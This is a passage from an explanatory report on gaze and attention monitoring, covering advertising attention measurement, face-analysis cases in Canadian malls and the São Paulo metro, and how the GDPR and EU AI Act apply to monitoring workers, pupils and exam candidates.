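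The subtraction assumes that the person mostly watched the advert. If a laptop user instead spends 80 per cent of the time looking at a television 50 centimetres to the left of the advert, her average gaze point is 40 centimetres to the left. After the correction, the television appears to be 10 centimetres from the centre of the screen and the advert 40 centimetres from it, so the software would record her as attentive whenever she watched television.

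Bishay and colleagues tested the full system, which also detects talking, drowsiness and absent viewers, on 520 recordings of real advert sessions. It reached an F1 score of 0.59 on computers and 0.77 on phones. They also report a score that combines the share of inattentive moments flagged with the share of attentive moments correctly left unflagged. That score was 0.83 on computers and 0.88 on phones. If those two shares were about equal, roughly 45 per cent of the moments the system flagged on computers were actually inattentive, and 68 per cent on phones. These figures cover only visible distraction, because the people who labelled the recordings counted viewers as inattentive if they looked away, talked, dozed or left.

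When the software found no face for more than a second, it classed the viewer as inattentive. The researchers checked these cases by hand and found that the viewer was inattentive in 81 per cent of them. Most errors involved faces that were too dark or partly outside the picture. If face detection fails more often for people with dark skin, as it seems to in exam software, panels may discard more of their reactions.

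Discarding inattentive viewers also changes what the test measures. Someone who picks up her phone because the advert bores her has reacted to it. A company that discards her data still learns how people respond when they watch, but it loses some of the evidence about whether they would watch at all.

### What the industry counts as attention

Companies sell attention figures based on anything from eye tracking to how far a person scrolls. In November 2025 two American industry bodies, the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB) and the Media Rating Council (MRC), published a common standard called *Attention Measurement Guidelines*. The IAB is a trade group, and the MRC audits companies that measure audiences.

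The guidelines separate attention from viewability, which means that enough of an advert was on the screen for someone to see it. A still advert must be viewable for one second, and a video for two consecutive seconds, before attention starts to count. After that, a viewer's attentive time can add up across interruptions. Companies may report attention without this minimum, but they must label it as non-standard. They must also have evidence that a person was present, though they don't need to know who.

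IAB and MRC recommend no particular method and warn that different methods may lead to different conclusions. They also tell advertisers not to treat attention as proof that an advert worked, since more attention may bring diminishing or even negative returns. However, they use "attention" to mean exposure, engagement, focus and cognitive impact, so two companies could both follow the guidelines and sell quite different measurements under the same name.

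Advertisers pay for the attention of many people whose gaze is never recorded. A company can record the gaze of a panel by webcam, train a model to predict it from signals such as how long an advert stays on the screen, and apply the model to millions of page views. This is much better for privacy than filming everyone. But if the webcam software systematically misjudges some viewers or some types of screen, the model will repeat those errors for people outside the panel.

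### Five million faces in Canadian shopping centres

In July 2018 someone at a shopping centre in Calgary photographed an electronic map displaying computer code, including the words "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer", and posted the picture on Reddit. Cadillac Fairview, which owned the centre, had put cameras behind the glass of such maps in 12 centres across Canada. It used the cameras for about eight weeks to estimate visitor numbers, ages and sexes.

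Canada's federal privacy commissioner investigated Cadillac Fairview jointly with the commissioners of Alberta and British Columbia. The company told them that the software only detected faces, worked in real time, and kept nothing except anonymous estimates of age and sex. The investigators copied data from a map and from the database of Mappedin, which supplied the system. *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2020) describes what they found.

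The software held a picture of each face in memory for a few milliseconds and used FaceNet, a face-recognition program, to turn it into a list of numbers. Two photographs of the same person produce similar lists, so anyone holding the lists could compare them with one made from a photograph on the internet. Mappedin had stored 5,061,324 lists, or roughly 7,000 a day for each centre, along with the time, the place and the estimated age and sex. Nobody knows how many people this covers, because anyone who left the camera's view and returned got a new number. Mappedin couldn't tell the investigators why it had kept the lists, because the programmer responsible had left. It also had 16 hours of test video, some of it with sound.

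The age estimates were crude because the software chose between eight age groups with gaps between them. For example, the groups skipped from 25 to 32 to 38 to 43, so no group was correct for a 35-year-old.

Cadillac Fairview argued that it had obtained any consent it needed through its privacy policy. The policy's sentence about predicting visitors' demographics came about 2,300 words into a 5,000-word document. Stickers on the doors of the Toronto Eaton Centre mentioned video only for "safety and security", and an employee there seemed confused when an investigator asked for the policy. The commissioners concluded that the company should have asked each visitor for express consent at the map, before capturing their face. They found no evidence that the company had tried to identify anyone.

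The company rejected the findings, but it had already switched off the software, and it deleted all data it didn't need for legal purposes. It refused to promise to ask for express consent if it used the software again. The commissioners imposed no penalty.

Shoppers then tried to sue on behalf of everyone who had used the maps. In *Cleaver v. The Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2025), the Supreme Court of British Columbia refused to let the case proceed as a class action, and the province's Court of Appeal upheld the refusal in August 2026. The shoppers had offered no usable evidence that the software recorded their faces or biometric data, according to the law firm Bennett Jones' summary, *BC Court Of Appeal* (2026). The commissioners' report didn't help them, because the lower court treated it as hearsay. The appeal judges also saw no sign that anyone had suffered damage, according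 to Mach's *BCCA* (2026).

This outcome does not fit easily with the evidence. According to the lower court's summary, the company's expert described more than five million records, each with a list of 128 numbers representing a face. The parties disagreed about whether such a list could identify anyone, and the refusal to certify the case left that question unresolved.

### The advertising doors of the São Paulo metro

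In 2018 ViaQuatro, which runs Line 4 of the São Paulo metro, installed "interactive doors" at seven stations, with advertising screens and cameras that filmed the passengers in front of them. The technology came from the American company AdMobilize, according to Biometric Update's *Metro facial biometrics, emotion, gender detection system legitimacy disputed in Brazil court*. The consumer institute Idec sued the same year. A judge ordered ViaQuatro to switch off the cameras within 48 hours or pay 50,000 reais a day, and later ordered it to cover the lenses with stickers.

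ViaQuatro argued that the doors detected faces without recognising them and produced only statistics. It said these included the number of people and views, attention time, age group, gender and emotions. It also said adverts were a lawful source of income for the metro.

In May 2021 the 37th Civil Court of São Paulo (2021) ruled against the company, mainly because it had not proved its claims. As the operator of a public service, ViaQuatro had to show that the system neither stored personal data nor recognised faces, but it never asked for an expert examination of the doors. It relied instead on an expert report from another lawsuit, which the judge excluded because Idec had not taken part in producing it. The judge also noted that the expert had examined identical equipment rather than the doors themselves.

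The judge added that ViaQuatro would have lost even if the system recognised nobody. The company had used passengers' images for profit without telling them, and merely detecting a face came close to processing biometric data, for which Brazilian law required specific consent in this case. She distinguished the door cameras from security cameras, which protect passengers. The public prosecutor called the system a compulsory market survey, which is apt because commuters can't easily avoid the platform. Some of the people filmed were children, who have special protection under Brazilian law.

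Idec had asked for 100 million reais in damages. The judge awarded 100,000, partly because there was no proof that anyone had shared the images or stored them permanently. The judge also banned any further collection without consent. Idec (2023) reported that in May 2023 an appeal court raised the award to 500,000 reais, about 100,000 US dollars at the time. ViaQuatro could still appeal.

Both cases depended largely on who had to prove what. In São Paulo, the company lost because it couldn't prove that its system was harmless. In British Columbia, the shoppers lost partly because they couldn't prove that the software had recorded them, although investigators with legal powers had found the database.

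### What "we store nothing" leaves open

In November 2025 a Reddit user posted a picture of a notice about face detection on billboards near Toronto's Union Station. The operator, Cineplex Digital Media, said that the billboards estimated only age and sex, did so within milliseconds and stored no images or personal data (Global News, *Canada’s privacy commissioner probing facial detection ads near Union Station*, 2025). The Peak, a Canadian newsletter, reports that the billboards used these estimates to choose adverts and that, according to Cineplex, they had been there for about three years. The federal privacy commissioner has opened an investigation.

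In *Toronto DooH Screens Trigger Privacy Fuss Over Absolutely Nothing*, published in a signage industry trade publication, Haynes (2025) defends the billboards and argues that such alarms repeatedly come to nothing. If the billboards do only what the operator says, the harm to any one passer-by is small, because an advertiser can't learn anything about a particular woman from an hourly total of women in their thirties.

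Even a system that stores nothing must capture a face before it can analyse it. Canadian regulators treat this as collecting personal information, however briefly the image exists. In August 2025, Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner reached a similar conclusion about snack machines with face detection at the University of Waterloo (*Privacy Complaint PX24-00001*). Processing images on the device reduces the risk of later misuse, but it doesn't give people a chance to refuse.

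A passer-by has no way to check the claim, because a lens looks the same whether the software behind it counts faces, recognises them or records video. The notice in Toronto gave only the company's own account, and part of that was wrong. CP24's *What to know about the ads that could be recording you* (2025) reports that the poster gave the billboards' location as inside the bus terminal, when they were on the way to it. European data-protection law also requires notice, but someone close enough to read a small poster may already be on camera. Charles Finlay, a cybersecurity specialist at Toronto Metropolitan University, told Global News that trusting the company was "a leap of faith". An operator can also give false assurances sincerely, as Cadillac Fairview's case suggests, since its assurances were wrong and its supplier held the data.

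The software can also change while the sign stays the same. Cadillac Fairview's cameras did nothing when it first installed them. Mappedin added the analysis software in June 2017, removed it that December and brought it back the following May. A shopper using the map would have noticed no difference. An update could also make a face-counting sign estimate emotions, which the EU's AI Act bans at work and in schools but not on billboards. A sign's owner can change too, as when Cineplex completed the sale of its billboard business to the American company Creative Realities on 7 November, five days after the Reddit post.

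Operators could make their claim much more believable by letting outsiders inspect the software and the data leaving the device, then inspect them again after each update. If they need only a headcount, they could use an overhead depth sensor that never captures a usable picture of a face.

### Suspicious looks

Some companies also sell software that searches security video for suspicious behaviour, which may include the way people look around. In 2019, for example, the Japanese start-up Vaak attracted attention with software meant to spot shoplifters by signs such as fidgeting and restlessness. The São Paulo judge's approval of security cameras doesn't settle whether such software is acceptable, because she was discussing filming for safety, not software that guesses intentions.

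There is little evidence that gaze reveals bad intentions. *Cues to Deception* (2003), by Bella DePaulo and colleagues, combined many experiments and found that liars avoided eye contact no more than people telling the truth. A 2013 GAO report on airport officers who watched passengers for signs of stress or deception found that people judge deception from behaviour no better than chance, or only slightly better. Software trained on such judgements would probably repeat their mistakes.

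Because thieves are rare, even good software would mostly flag innocent people, as attention detectors do. Many of those flagged might just have been looking around for staff.

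## Can people refuse, and what does European data-protection law require?

Few of the people in the cases so far could realistically refuse. The New Jersey worker says she lost her job because she objected, and a São Paulo commuter has no other platform to wait on. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, consent given without a real choice is invalid. But consent is only one of six grounds on which the GDPR lets an organisation use personal data. An employer without valid consent may still monitor its staff if it can show that the monitoring is necessary and proportionate.

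### Four conditions, four people

Article 4 of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of what a person wants. Under Article 7, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The table applies the main conditions to four people whom a camera might watch.

| | Informed | Specific | Freely given | Revocable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee with attention software on her work laptop | Possible, if the employer explains the scores and who sees them | Fails if one signature covers security, attendance and productivity | Rarely, since she depends on the employer for her income | Only if she can switch it off without consequences |
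| Pupil in a classroom with cameras | Hard for a child, so parents often sign | Fails if attendance and attention come as a package | Rarely, since the school marks and disciplines her | Hard, because one camera films the whole class |
| Candidate with no other way to sit an exam | Partly, since vendors seldom publish what triggers a flag | Fails if she must accept recording, identification and flagging together | No | Not during the exam, unless she abandons it |
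| Passer-by at an advertising screen | Hardly, if the camera sees her before she can read the notice | She has not agreed to anything | Only if she can easily take another route | She can't find her own record to withdraw it |

To be informed about gaze monitoring, people would need to know what eye movements can reveal, and few do. *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* reports surveys of 525 people in the United States and 525 in Germany about eye tracking in augmented-reality glasses and phones. Participants were generally concerned once they knew what others could infer from the data. They were less comfortable with inferences about sexual preference or identity than with inferences about alertness or stress. The devices were imaginary, so the surveys don't show how people would behave at work. But an employee who agrees to an "attention check" might well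 refuse if told what else the data could reveal.

The requirement that consent be specific is easier to meet, because an exam company could ask separately about recording, identification and gaze flags. Under Recital 43 of the GDPR, consent is presumed not to be free if people can't agree to different uses separately where that would be appropriate, or if they must consent to get a service that doesn't require that consent.

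The hardest condition for valid consent is usually that people give it freely. A 2017 opinion on data processing at work said that employees are "seldom in a position to freely give, refuse or revoke consent". It came from WP29, a committee of national regulators since replaced by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The board's 2020 guidelines on consent allow exceptions, such as when a film crew wants to film part of an office and anyone who declines gets an equivalent desk elsewhere for the day, or when a state school asks pupils whether it may print their photographs in a magazine. People in these examples can refuse without being disadvantaged, which is rarely true when the purpose of monitoring is to judge them.

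A university can't make the exam candidate's consent valid by arguing that she could have enrolled elsewhere. According to a JD Supra summary of the guidelines, an organisation that tells people "consent or don't use my services" can't rely on the fact that they could choose another provider.

In its guidelines on video devices, the EDPB rejects the idea that a passer-by consents simply by walking into an area marked as under surveillance. An advertising screen could ask people to press a button before the camera starts, but the advertiser would then learn only about those who pressed it.

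### Does unequal power defeat consent?

Consent normally makes something acceptable because the person could have refused. Someone who hands over her diary to keep her job has shown only that she would rather lose her privacy than her income. For this reason, Recital 43 of the GDPR excludes consent as a legal ground for processing personal data where there is a "clear imbalance" between the parties, especially where one is a public authority.

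One objection is that adults often accept unpleasant conditions. Pilots undergo medical examinations, and candidates in an ordinary exam hall hand over their phones and let a stranger watch them for three hours. Few people think an employment contract is void because the worker needs the wage. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a person with only bad options still chooses voluntarily if everyone who narrowed those options acted within their rights. Ignoring a person's agreement may also harm them, since a parent who works from home might gladly accept a photograph every few minutes to avoid commuting.

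Nozick's condition doesn't settle the main question, though, because the two sides disagree about whether an employer has the right to make eye tracking a condition of work. The worker's signature can't resolve that dispute. Labour law already rules out many conditions even when a worker agrees to them. A worker can't sign away her right to a safe workplace, however willing she is, partly because other workers would then come under pressure to do the same.

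The parent who wants to work from home also loses less than the objection suggests. If her consent doesn't count, the employer can still use the webcam, but has to justify it on other grounds. The pilot's medical examination is easy to justify because passengers' lives depend on it. An attention score for office workers might not be justified, and if the employee's signature were enough, the employer wouldn't have to show that it was.

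Refusal is also visible to the employer. Suppose 200 employees may decline attention scoring and ten do. A manager deciding whom to dismiss has 190 scores and ten blanks. Even if she sincerely promises to ignore the blanks, the ten employees can't know whether she ignored them.

The argument that workers can't freely refuse because employers have power over them is rather crude. A senior engineer with three job offers can easily refuse her employer, but the law would still presume that she can't. That seems an acceptable drawback when the alternative is to ask each worker to prove that she was afraid.

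### Agreeing as a group

Workers who can't refuse monitoring individually may be able to do so collectively. Article 88 of the GDPR lets EU countries adopt more specific rules for employment, by law or through collective agreements. In Germany, the works council, which employees elect, has a say in the introduction of technical devices intended to monitor behaviour or performance, and labour courts apply this to devices that are merely capable of it. If the council and the employer can't agree, an arbitration board decides. A works council can hire an expert, ask what makes the system flag someone and bargain over who sees the result, which a new employee handed a consent form can hardly do.

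The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2024 that works agreements between employers and works councils must comply with the GDPR's general rules, including the requirement of necessity, and that courts may review this fully. The case concerned a German company that had moved staff data to its American parent's system. The limit especially protects minorities within the workforce. A works council might accept gaze scoring in return for more home working, and most employees might be content, while a colleague with nystagmus would get a bad score every day.

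Consultation is weaker than a right of veto because the employer can listen and go ahead anyway. It still gives managers facts they lack, such as which jobs involve reading on paper. Pupils and exam candidates sometimes have councils that can be consulted, though these have less power. Student councils at the University of Amsterdam went to court over Proctorio and lost in 2020 and again on appeal in 2021. The judges accepted that supervising exams during the pandemic was part of the university's public task. Passers-by have no council, so they depend on regulators and organisations such as Idec in Brazil.

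### When are gaze data personal, biometric or about health?

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. An employee's gaze log or attention score qualifies. Removing her name may not change this, since researchers have matched recordings of the same person using five seconds of eye movement. Whether data are personal can also depend on who holds them. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held that coded data may be personal for an organisation that can trace them back to individuals but not for a recipient that has no realistic means of doing so. A software company that receives nameless gaze traces might therefore fall outside the GDPR for those traces, but the employer would still be covered because it can compare them with recordings of its own staff.

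A billboard's hourly total of viewers is usually anonymous, but the GDPR, like Canadian law, covers the brief filming of faces that produces it.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of certain data, including health data and biometric data used to identify someone uniquely, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Article 4 defines biometric data as data that result from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that "allow or confirm" the person's unique identification. The AI Act's definition omits the identification condition, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains.

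Ordinary gaze estimation therefore falls outside Article 9. Software that estimates two gaze angles from a face and records that the person looked away for six seconds has not identified her, even though she is logged in under her own name. Article 9 applies if the same software compares her face with her identity card, or uses her eye movements to check that she is still the person sitting there. The EDPB's video guidelines make the same distinction for shops. A camera that estimates customers' age and sex to choose an advert falls outside Article 9 as long as it creates no template that could single anyone out, but Article 9 applies if the camera recognises returning customers to keep showing them tailored adverts.

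It is harder to say when data counts as health data. Under the same guidelines, a video of someone wearing glasses or using a wheelchair is not health data in itself, but it becomes sensitive once someone processes it to deduce a condition. In a 2022 case about officials' published declarations, the Court of Justice went further, holding that the name of an official's partner is sensitive if a reader can deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. By that reasoning, a worker could argue that a daily attention score is health data if it lets her manager guess at an eye condition. An employer would reply that almost any performance record could then count, since illness affects most work. None of the decisions below settles the question.

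### What an employer or school must show instead

An organisation that can't rely on consent needs another ground under Article 6. A truck maker can rely on a legal obligation, because EU law requires the distraction warning. State schools and universities usually rely on a public task, which must have a basis in law. Private employers usually rely on their legitimate interests. The interest must be real, the monitoring must be necessary to serve it, and the worker's interests and rights must not outweigh it.

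Gaze monitoring at a desk is most likely to fail on necessity, because employers can usually protect data or judge output without it. In its 2017 opinion, WP29 called software that records home workers' keystrokes, screens or webcam footage disproportionate, and thought employers very unlikely to be able to rely on legitimate interests as a legal ground for it. It also considered automated monitoring of workers' facial expressions generally unlawful. The opinion isn't binding, but regulators still cite it.

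If the data fall under Article 9, the organisation also needs one of that article's exceptions. For a university, the realistic options are explicit consent, which usually fails, and a law that authorises the processing for reasons of substantial public interest.

The organisation must also carry out an impact assessment before monitoring starts if the risk to people is likely to be high. In the assessment, it must describe the system, justify its necessity, and set out the risks and how it will reduce them. Regulators expect an assessment in most cases that meet two of nine criteria, which include systematic monitoring, new technology and people in a weak position, such as employees and children. Gaze monitoring at work or in school would normally meet all three. Where appropriate, the organisation must ask the people concerned or their representatives for their views. If it can't reduce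 a high risk, it must consult the regulator before monitoring starts.

The GDPR also prohibits reusing personal data for a new purpose unless that purpose is compatible with the original one, the person consents or a law allows it. Compatibility depends partly on the link between the purposes, the relationship between the parties and the possible consequences. A company that recorded its video meetings for absent colleagues would struggle to justify running gaze software on the recordings a year later to see who had been listening.

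Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have serious effects. Having a person in the process avoids the restriction only if that person has real power to change the outcome. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a case in which Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to overrule the software, and nobody had heard the drivers' side. A manager who dismisses someone over a gaze score without watching the video would raise a similar problem.

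### Faces at the classroom door

The first GDPR fine in Sweden concerned an attendance trial at an upper secondary school in Skellefteå. A camera recognised the faces of 22 pupils in one class for three weeks to record who was present. According to the IAPP's *How to interpret Sweden's first GDPR fine on facial recognition in school*, the school board expected automatic registers to save 17,280 working hours a year. It kept the data on an offline computer in a locked cabinet, obtained the guardians' explicit consent and let pupils stay out of the trial.

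The Swedish regulator nevertheless fined the municipality 200,000 kronor, about 20,000 euros (IMY's *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019)). It held that the consent was invalid because of the imbalance of power between school and pupil, and that the school had less intrusive ways to take attendance. The school had also not done a proper impact assessment. An appeal court rejected the school's appeal in 2021, agreeing that the consent was not voluntary (MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021)). The decision is strict, since the trial was small and pupils could opt out, and it suggests that making a disproportionate system optional doesn't make it lawful.

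Institutions have kept making the same mistake. In March 2025 the Italian regulator, the Garante, fined a high school in Tropea for recording attendance biometrically (EDPB, *Biometrics for attendance recording. The Italian SA fines a high school*). In January 2026 it fined the online university eCampus 50,000 euros (Digital Policy Alert, *Data Protection Authority found use of biometric data by e-Campus Online University*). Garante Privacy (2026) describes a report that the university had used face recognition to check that people on a teacher-training course attended throughout. The university had asked them for consent but presented it as compulsory for taking the course and qualifying.

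### Bocconi and the exam software

Bocconi, a private university in Milan, used Respondus Monitor for remote exams during the pandemic. A student complained, and in September 2021 the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, fined the university 200,000 euros. Bocconi had argued that it processed no biometric data because a professor compared the student's photograph with the person, but Respondus had stated that its software creates a biometric template to check that the same person stays in front of the screen. EDRi's *No biometric surveillance for Italian students during exams* (2021) reports the Garante's reasoning that no Italian law authorised biometric processing to supervise exams, and that students couldn't freely consent when a degree with legal value was at stake.

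The Garante's second finding is more directly relevant to gaze. It classed the software's analysis of students' behaviour, which alerts the professor to anomalies, as partly automated profiling. It added that such monitoring could affect students emotionally and that errors in the alerts could indirectly affect their results. According to Portolano Cavallo's *The Italian Data Protection Authority fines Italian university Bocconi*, it banned further profiling of students as well as further use of their biometric data. Switching off the face comparison would therefore have addressed only part of the ban.

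Italy's highest court, the Corte di Cassazione, confirmed the broad reading of biometric data in *Ordinanza n. 12967 del 13/05/2024* (2024). It held that processing exam videos or photographs in a way that allows unique identification is biometric, even if a human makes the final check. Bocconi's fine later fell to 150,000 euros, according to Constructor's *How to Run Exam Monitoring in Italy Without Getting Fined* (2026). Constructor, which sells exam software, argues that Italian regulators object to how institutions deploy biometric monitoring, not to the monitoring itself. This argument has some merit, but if no law authorises the monitoring, a university cannot fix that by improving its paperwork.

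### Scoring emotions and idle minutes

Budapest Bank recorded its customer-service calls, and every night software searched the new recordings for keywords and guessed the callers' emotions. It ranked customers by how angry or dissatisfied they seemed, and staff chose whom to call back. The bank stored the results with the recordings for 45 days. It also used the results to rate the work of its nearly 180 call handlers, according to Chambers' *The Current Regulatory Framework for AI-driven Voice Analytics*.

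The Hungarian regulator fined the bank 250 million forints (about 650,000 euros) in February 2022. The bank had relied on its legitimate interests, but CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI* explains that it had not separated purposes such as keeping customers and improving efficiency, or weighed each one. The bank had identified a high risk in its own impact assessment but offered no real remedy. According to the EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), it had not told callers about the analysis or given them any technical means of objecting. The regulator ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions, and a court later upheld the decision (Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*).

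The regulator did not explicitly classify the voice data as biometric, so the bank lost under the ordinary data-protection rules, which could also cover gaze scores. The regulator also required a separate balancing test for employees because of their subordinate position and hinted, in CMS's reading, that only freely given consent could justify such analysis. On that reading, an employer would have almost no lawful way to score emotions even without the AI Act, because employees can seldom consent freely.

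A French decision from December 2024 comes closer to attention monitoring. The regulator, CNIL, fined a property company 40,000 euros for software that counted periods of three to 15 minutes without typing or mouse movement as inactivity, for which pay could be deducted. Cameras also filmed the staff continuously, with sound. CNIL pointed out that people who aren't typing or moving the mouse may be working, for example in a meeting or on the phone. People who look away from the screen may also be working.

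### Britain's guidance on monitoring workers

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, with some later changes. In October 2023 its data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published guidance on monitoring workers that covers cameras, webcams and keystroke logging. The ICO considers consent usually unsuitable at work because of the imbalance of power. It wants employers to choose the least intrusive means, tell workers what they monitor and why, and consult them or their representatives unless there is a good reason not to. It also says workers have a stronger claim to privacy at home than in the office, which counts against using webcams to monitor home workers. The ICO accepts covert monitoring only in exceptional cases, such as suspected crime.

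The ICO applied similar reasoning in February 2024, when it ordered Serco Leisure, which runs sports centres, to stop using face recognition and fingerprints to record attendance. The system covered more than 2,000 workers at 38 sites. Serco had not offered workers a clear alternative, such as a card or fob, and the ICO found that the company had not shown why it needed biometrics. The ICO ordered Serco to delete any data it was not legally required to keep, but imposed no fine.

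### The proposed EU amendments

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other laws. The European Parliament approved separate amendments to the AI Act in June 2026 (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)), but the GDPR changes are not yet law. National governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026)). The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can the two negotiate a final text (Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026)). Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments (noyb's *Ranking* (2026)).

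The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, which might have taken some gaze recordings without names outside the GDPR. The governments rejected this, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They support a new exception for checking identity with biometric data. Under an earlier draft, described in Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, the person would decide when and how to use her data, and the organisation could not read it in decrypted form. A student might then prove her identity with a face scan that stays on her own phone. The exception would hardly cover software like Bocconi's, which monitored the student's face throughout the exam under the university's control.

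For monitored workers, the most important proposal concerns the right to see their own data. Turki reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the Commission's proposed changes to four cases that workers or regulators had won. In one, Uber drivers had used access requests to find out how the company's systems matched, priced and rated them, and an Amsterdam court upheld their claims in 2023. Under the proposal, an employer could resist a request by arguing that the worker wants evidence for an employment dispute. A worker whom software has flagged for looking away for an hour usually needs the employer's records for that purpose. The study comes from a trade union institute and predicts how courts would read a text that may still change.

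The Commission also proposed letting an organisation justify a fully automated decision as necessary even where a human could have made it. The governments' first compromise draft dropped that change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

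## When does the EU AI Act ban attention monitoring?

Under the GDPR, an employer or school can still argue that its monitoring is necessary. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risks, rules out that argument for software that infers people's emotions at work or in education. Article 5(1)(f) has banned such software since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Neither consent nor a careful impact assessment makes it lawful. It is less clear whether the ban covers attention monitoring, mainly because the Act doesn't say whether attention is an emotion.

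### What the ban covers

The Act bans attention monitoring when someone sells, puts into service or uses an AI system to infer a person's emotions in a workplace or educational institution, unless the purpose is medical or safety-related. Both the vendor and the university that buys the software can therefore break the rule. A manager who watches a webcam feed herself and decides that an employee looks bored does not break it, because no AI system made the inference.

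The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) gives the most detailed interpretation. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but national regulators will probably start from them. The Commission reads "workplace" to include any physical or virtual space where people do tasks for an organisation, including cars, and it extends the term to trainees, volunteers and job candidates. Its reading of education includes public and private institutions, pupils of any age, online teaching and admissions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Dutch data-protection authority also counts home offices and distance learning. These definitions would cover most of the people whose monitoring earlier sections described, apart from shoppers and passers-by.

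The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the ban. The first is that emotion recognition software is unreliable and may discriminate, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and the same person may express one emotion in several ways. The second is that employers have more power than workers, and schools more than students. This imbalance of power explains why the ban covers only work and education, since the scientific objection applies equally to a billboard that reads emotions.

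The Commission interprets the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. The medical exception covers therapy with devices that carry the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules. Software that helps an autistic employee read colleagues' emotions could qualify, but not software that screens staff for burnout, depression or general stress. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. The employer also has to show that no less intrusive method would work, and may not reuse the data for anything else.

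Although the Act's text doesn't mention it, the Commission also allows a call centre to use emotion recognition to train its staff if the results never reach the human resources department and can't affect anyone's assessment or promotion. That seems sensible, but a court that read the exceptions as strictly as the Commission does elsewhere might not accept it.

### Eye movements as biometric data

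The Commission limits the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data. The ban therefore covers software that guesses a worker's mood from her face, voice or typing rhythm, but not software that guesses it from the wording of her emails. Like the GDPR's definition of biometric data, the Act's covers processed data about someone's body or behaviour, but it doesn't require that the data identify a particular person. The Commission lists eye tracking as behavioural biometric data, along with gait and heartbeat.

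The Future of Privacy Forum points out that Recital 14 of the AI Act's preamble calls for interpreting "biometric data" in the light of the GDPR, and argues that the Commission seems to have disregarded this. If the GDPR's definition applied, an employer could score boredom from gaze as long as the software couldn't recognise anyone by their eyes.

The Commission's reading is more convincing. The Act's wording supports it, and software can classify a person as bored without identifying her. A ban limited to systems that can also identify people would miss most of the systems it was meant to stop.

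### Six systems

The table applies the ban to six systems. Apart from the raised heads, the answers follow examples that the Commission has published.

| System | Position under the AI Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exam software that tracks a student's gaze point | Not banned, but high-risk | It infers no emotion |
| School software that infers students' interest and attention | Banned | The Commission treats this as emotion recognition in education |
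| Workplace software that measures boredom | Banned, unless lost concentration creates a specific danger | Boredom is an emotion, but there is a safety exception |
| A camera that detects a driver's fatigue | Not emotion recognition | Fatigue is a physical state |
| A camera that counts raised heads in a lecture hall | Unclear | Raising one's head is a visible movement, but universities treat it as a sign of attention |
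| A billboard that reads passers-by's emotions | Not banned, but high-risk | The ban stops at work and education |

Exam software that is otherwise allowed falls under the ban if it also looks for anxiety or emotional arousal. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers a system, such as a test monitor, that reads emotions only as a secondary function, but the Commission's example suggests that it does. In a footnote, the Commission adds that for a vendor placing a product on the market, it is enough that the technology can infer emotions. A vendor who offers universities an anxiety score as an optional setting would therefore be taking a risk.

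Whether the ban applies can depend on who requires the software as well as on what it does. At home, a student may use a language-learning app that infers her emotions, but her school may not require her to use it. The Commission makes an exception for role-play, such as when trainee actors or teachers practise with such software, provided the results can't affect their evaluation.

The exception for boredom would cover people who work with dangerous machines or chemicals. Their employer could use a boredom warning to prevent an accident but not to assess their performance. The exception wouldn't cover monitoring accountants to find out who is bored.

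Distraction is harder to classify than fatigue, the simplest of the six cases. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a car system that tracks eye closures and gaze to detect when a driver "loses focus", and treat it as outside emotion recognition. However, the explanation mentions only physical states (drowsiness, sleep and sudden illness), and a driver reading a message on her phone is wide awake. A distraction warning is still not banned, because it measures where she looks. Even if a court treated that as emotion recognition, the safety exception would apply.

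Counting raised heads is the hardest case to classify. The Commission lists head movements among the gestures that software may detect without recognising emotions, so counting raised heads is not emotion recognition in itself. This changes when someone uses the gesture to infer an emotion, and universities count raised heads because they take them as a sign of attention. If the software labels the count "attention", the Commission's example about students' interest and attention suggests that the ban applies. If the software reports only the count and a dean infers attention from it, the AI system has not made that inference, but a regulator could still argue that the university was using the system for that purpose.

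Reporting only a total may not help the university avoid the ban. The Commission excludes crowd-control systems that analyse the general noise and mood of a place, because they don't infer any particular person's emotions. But it treats a system that checks whether there are many angry faces as inferring individuals' emotions. A system that counts how many heads are up also has to classify each head first.

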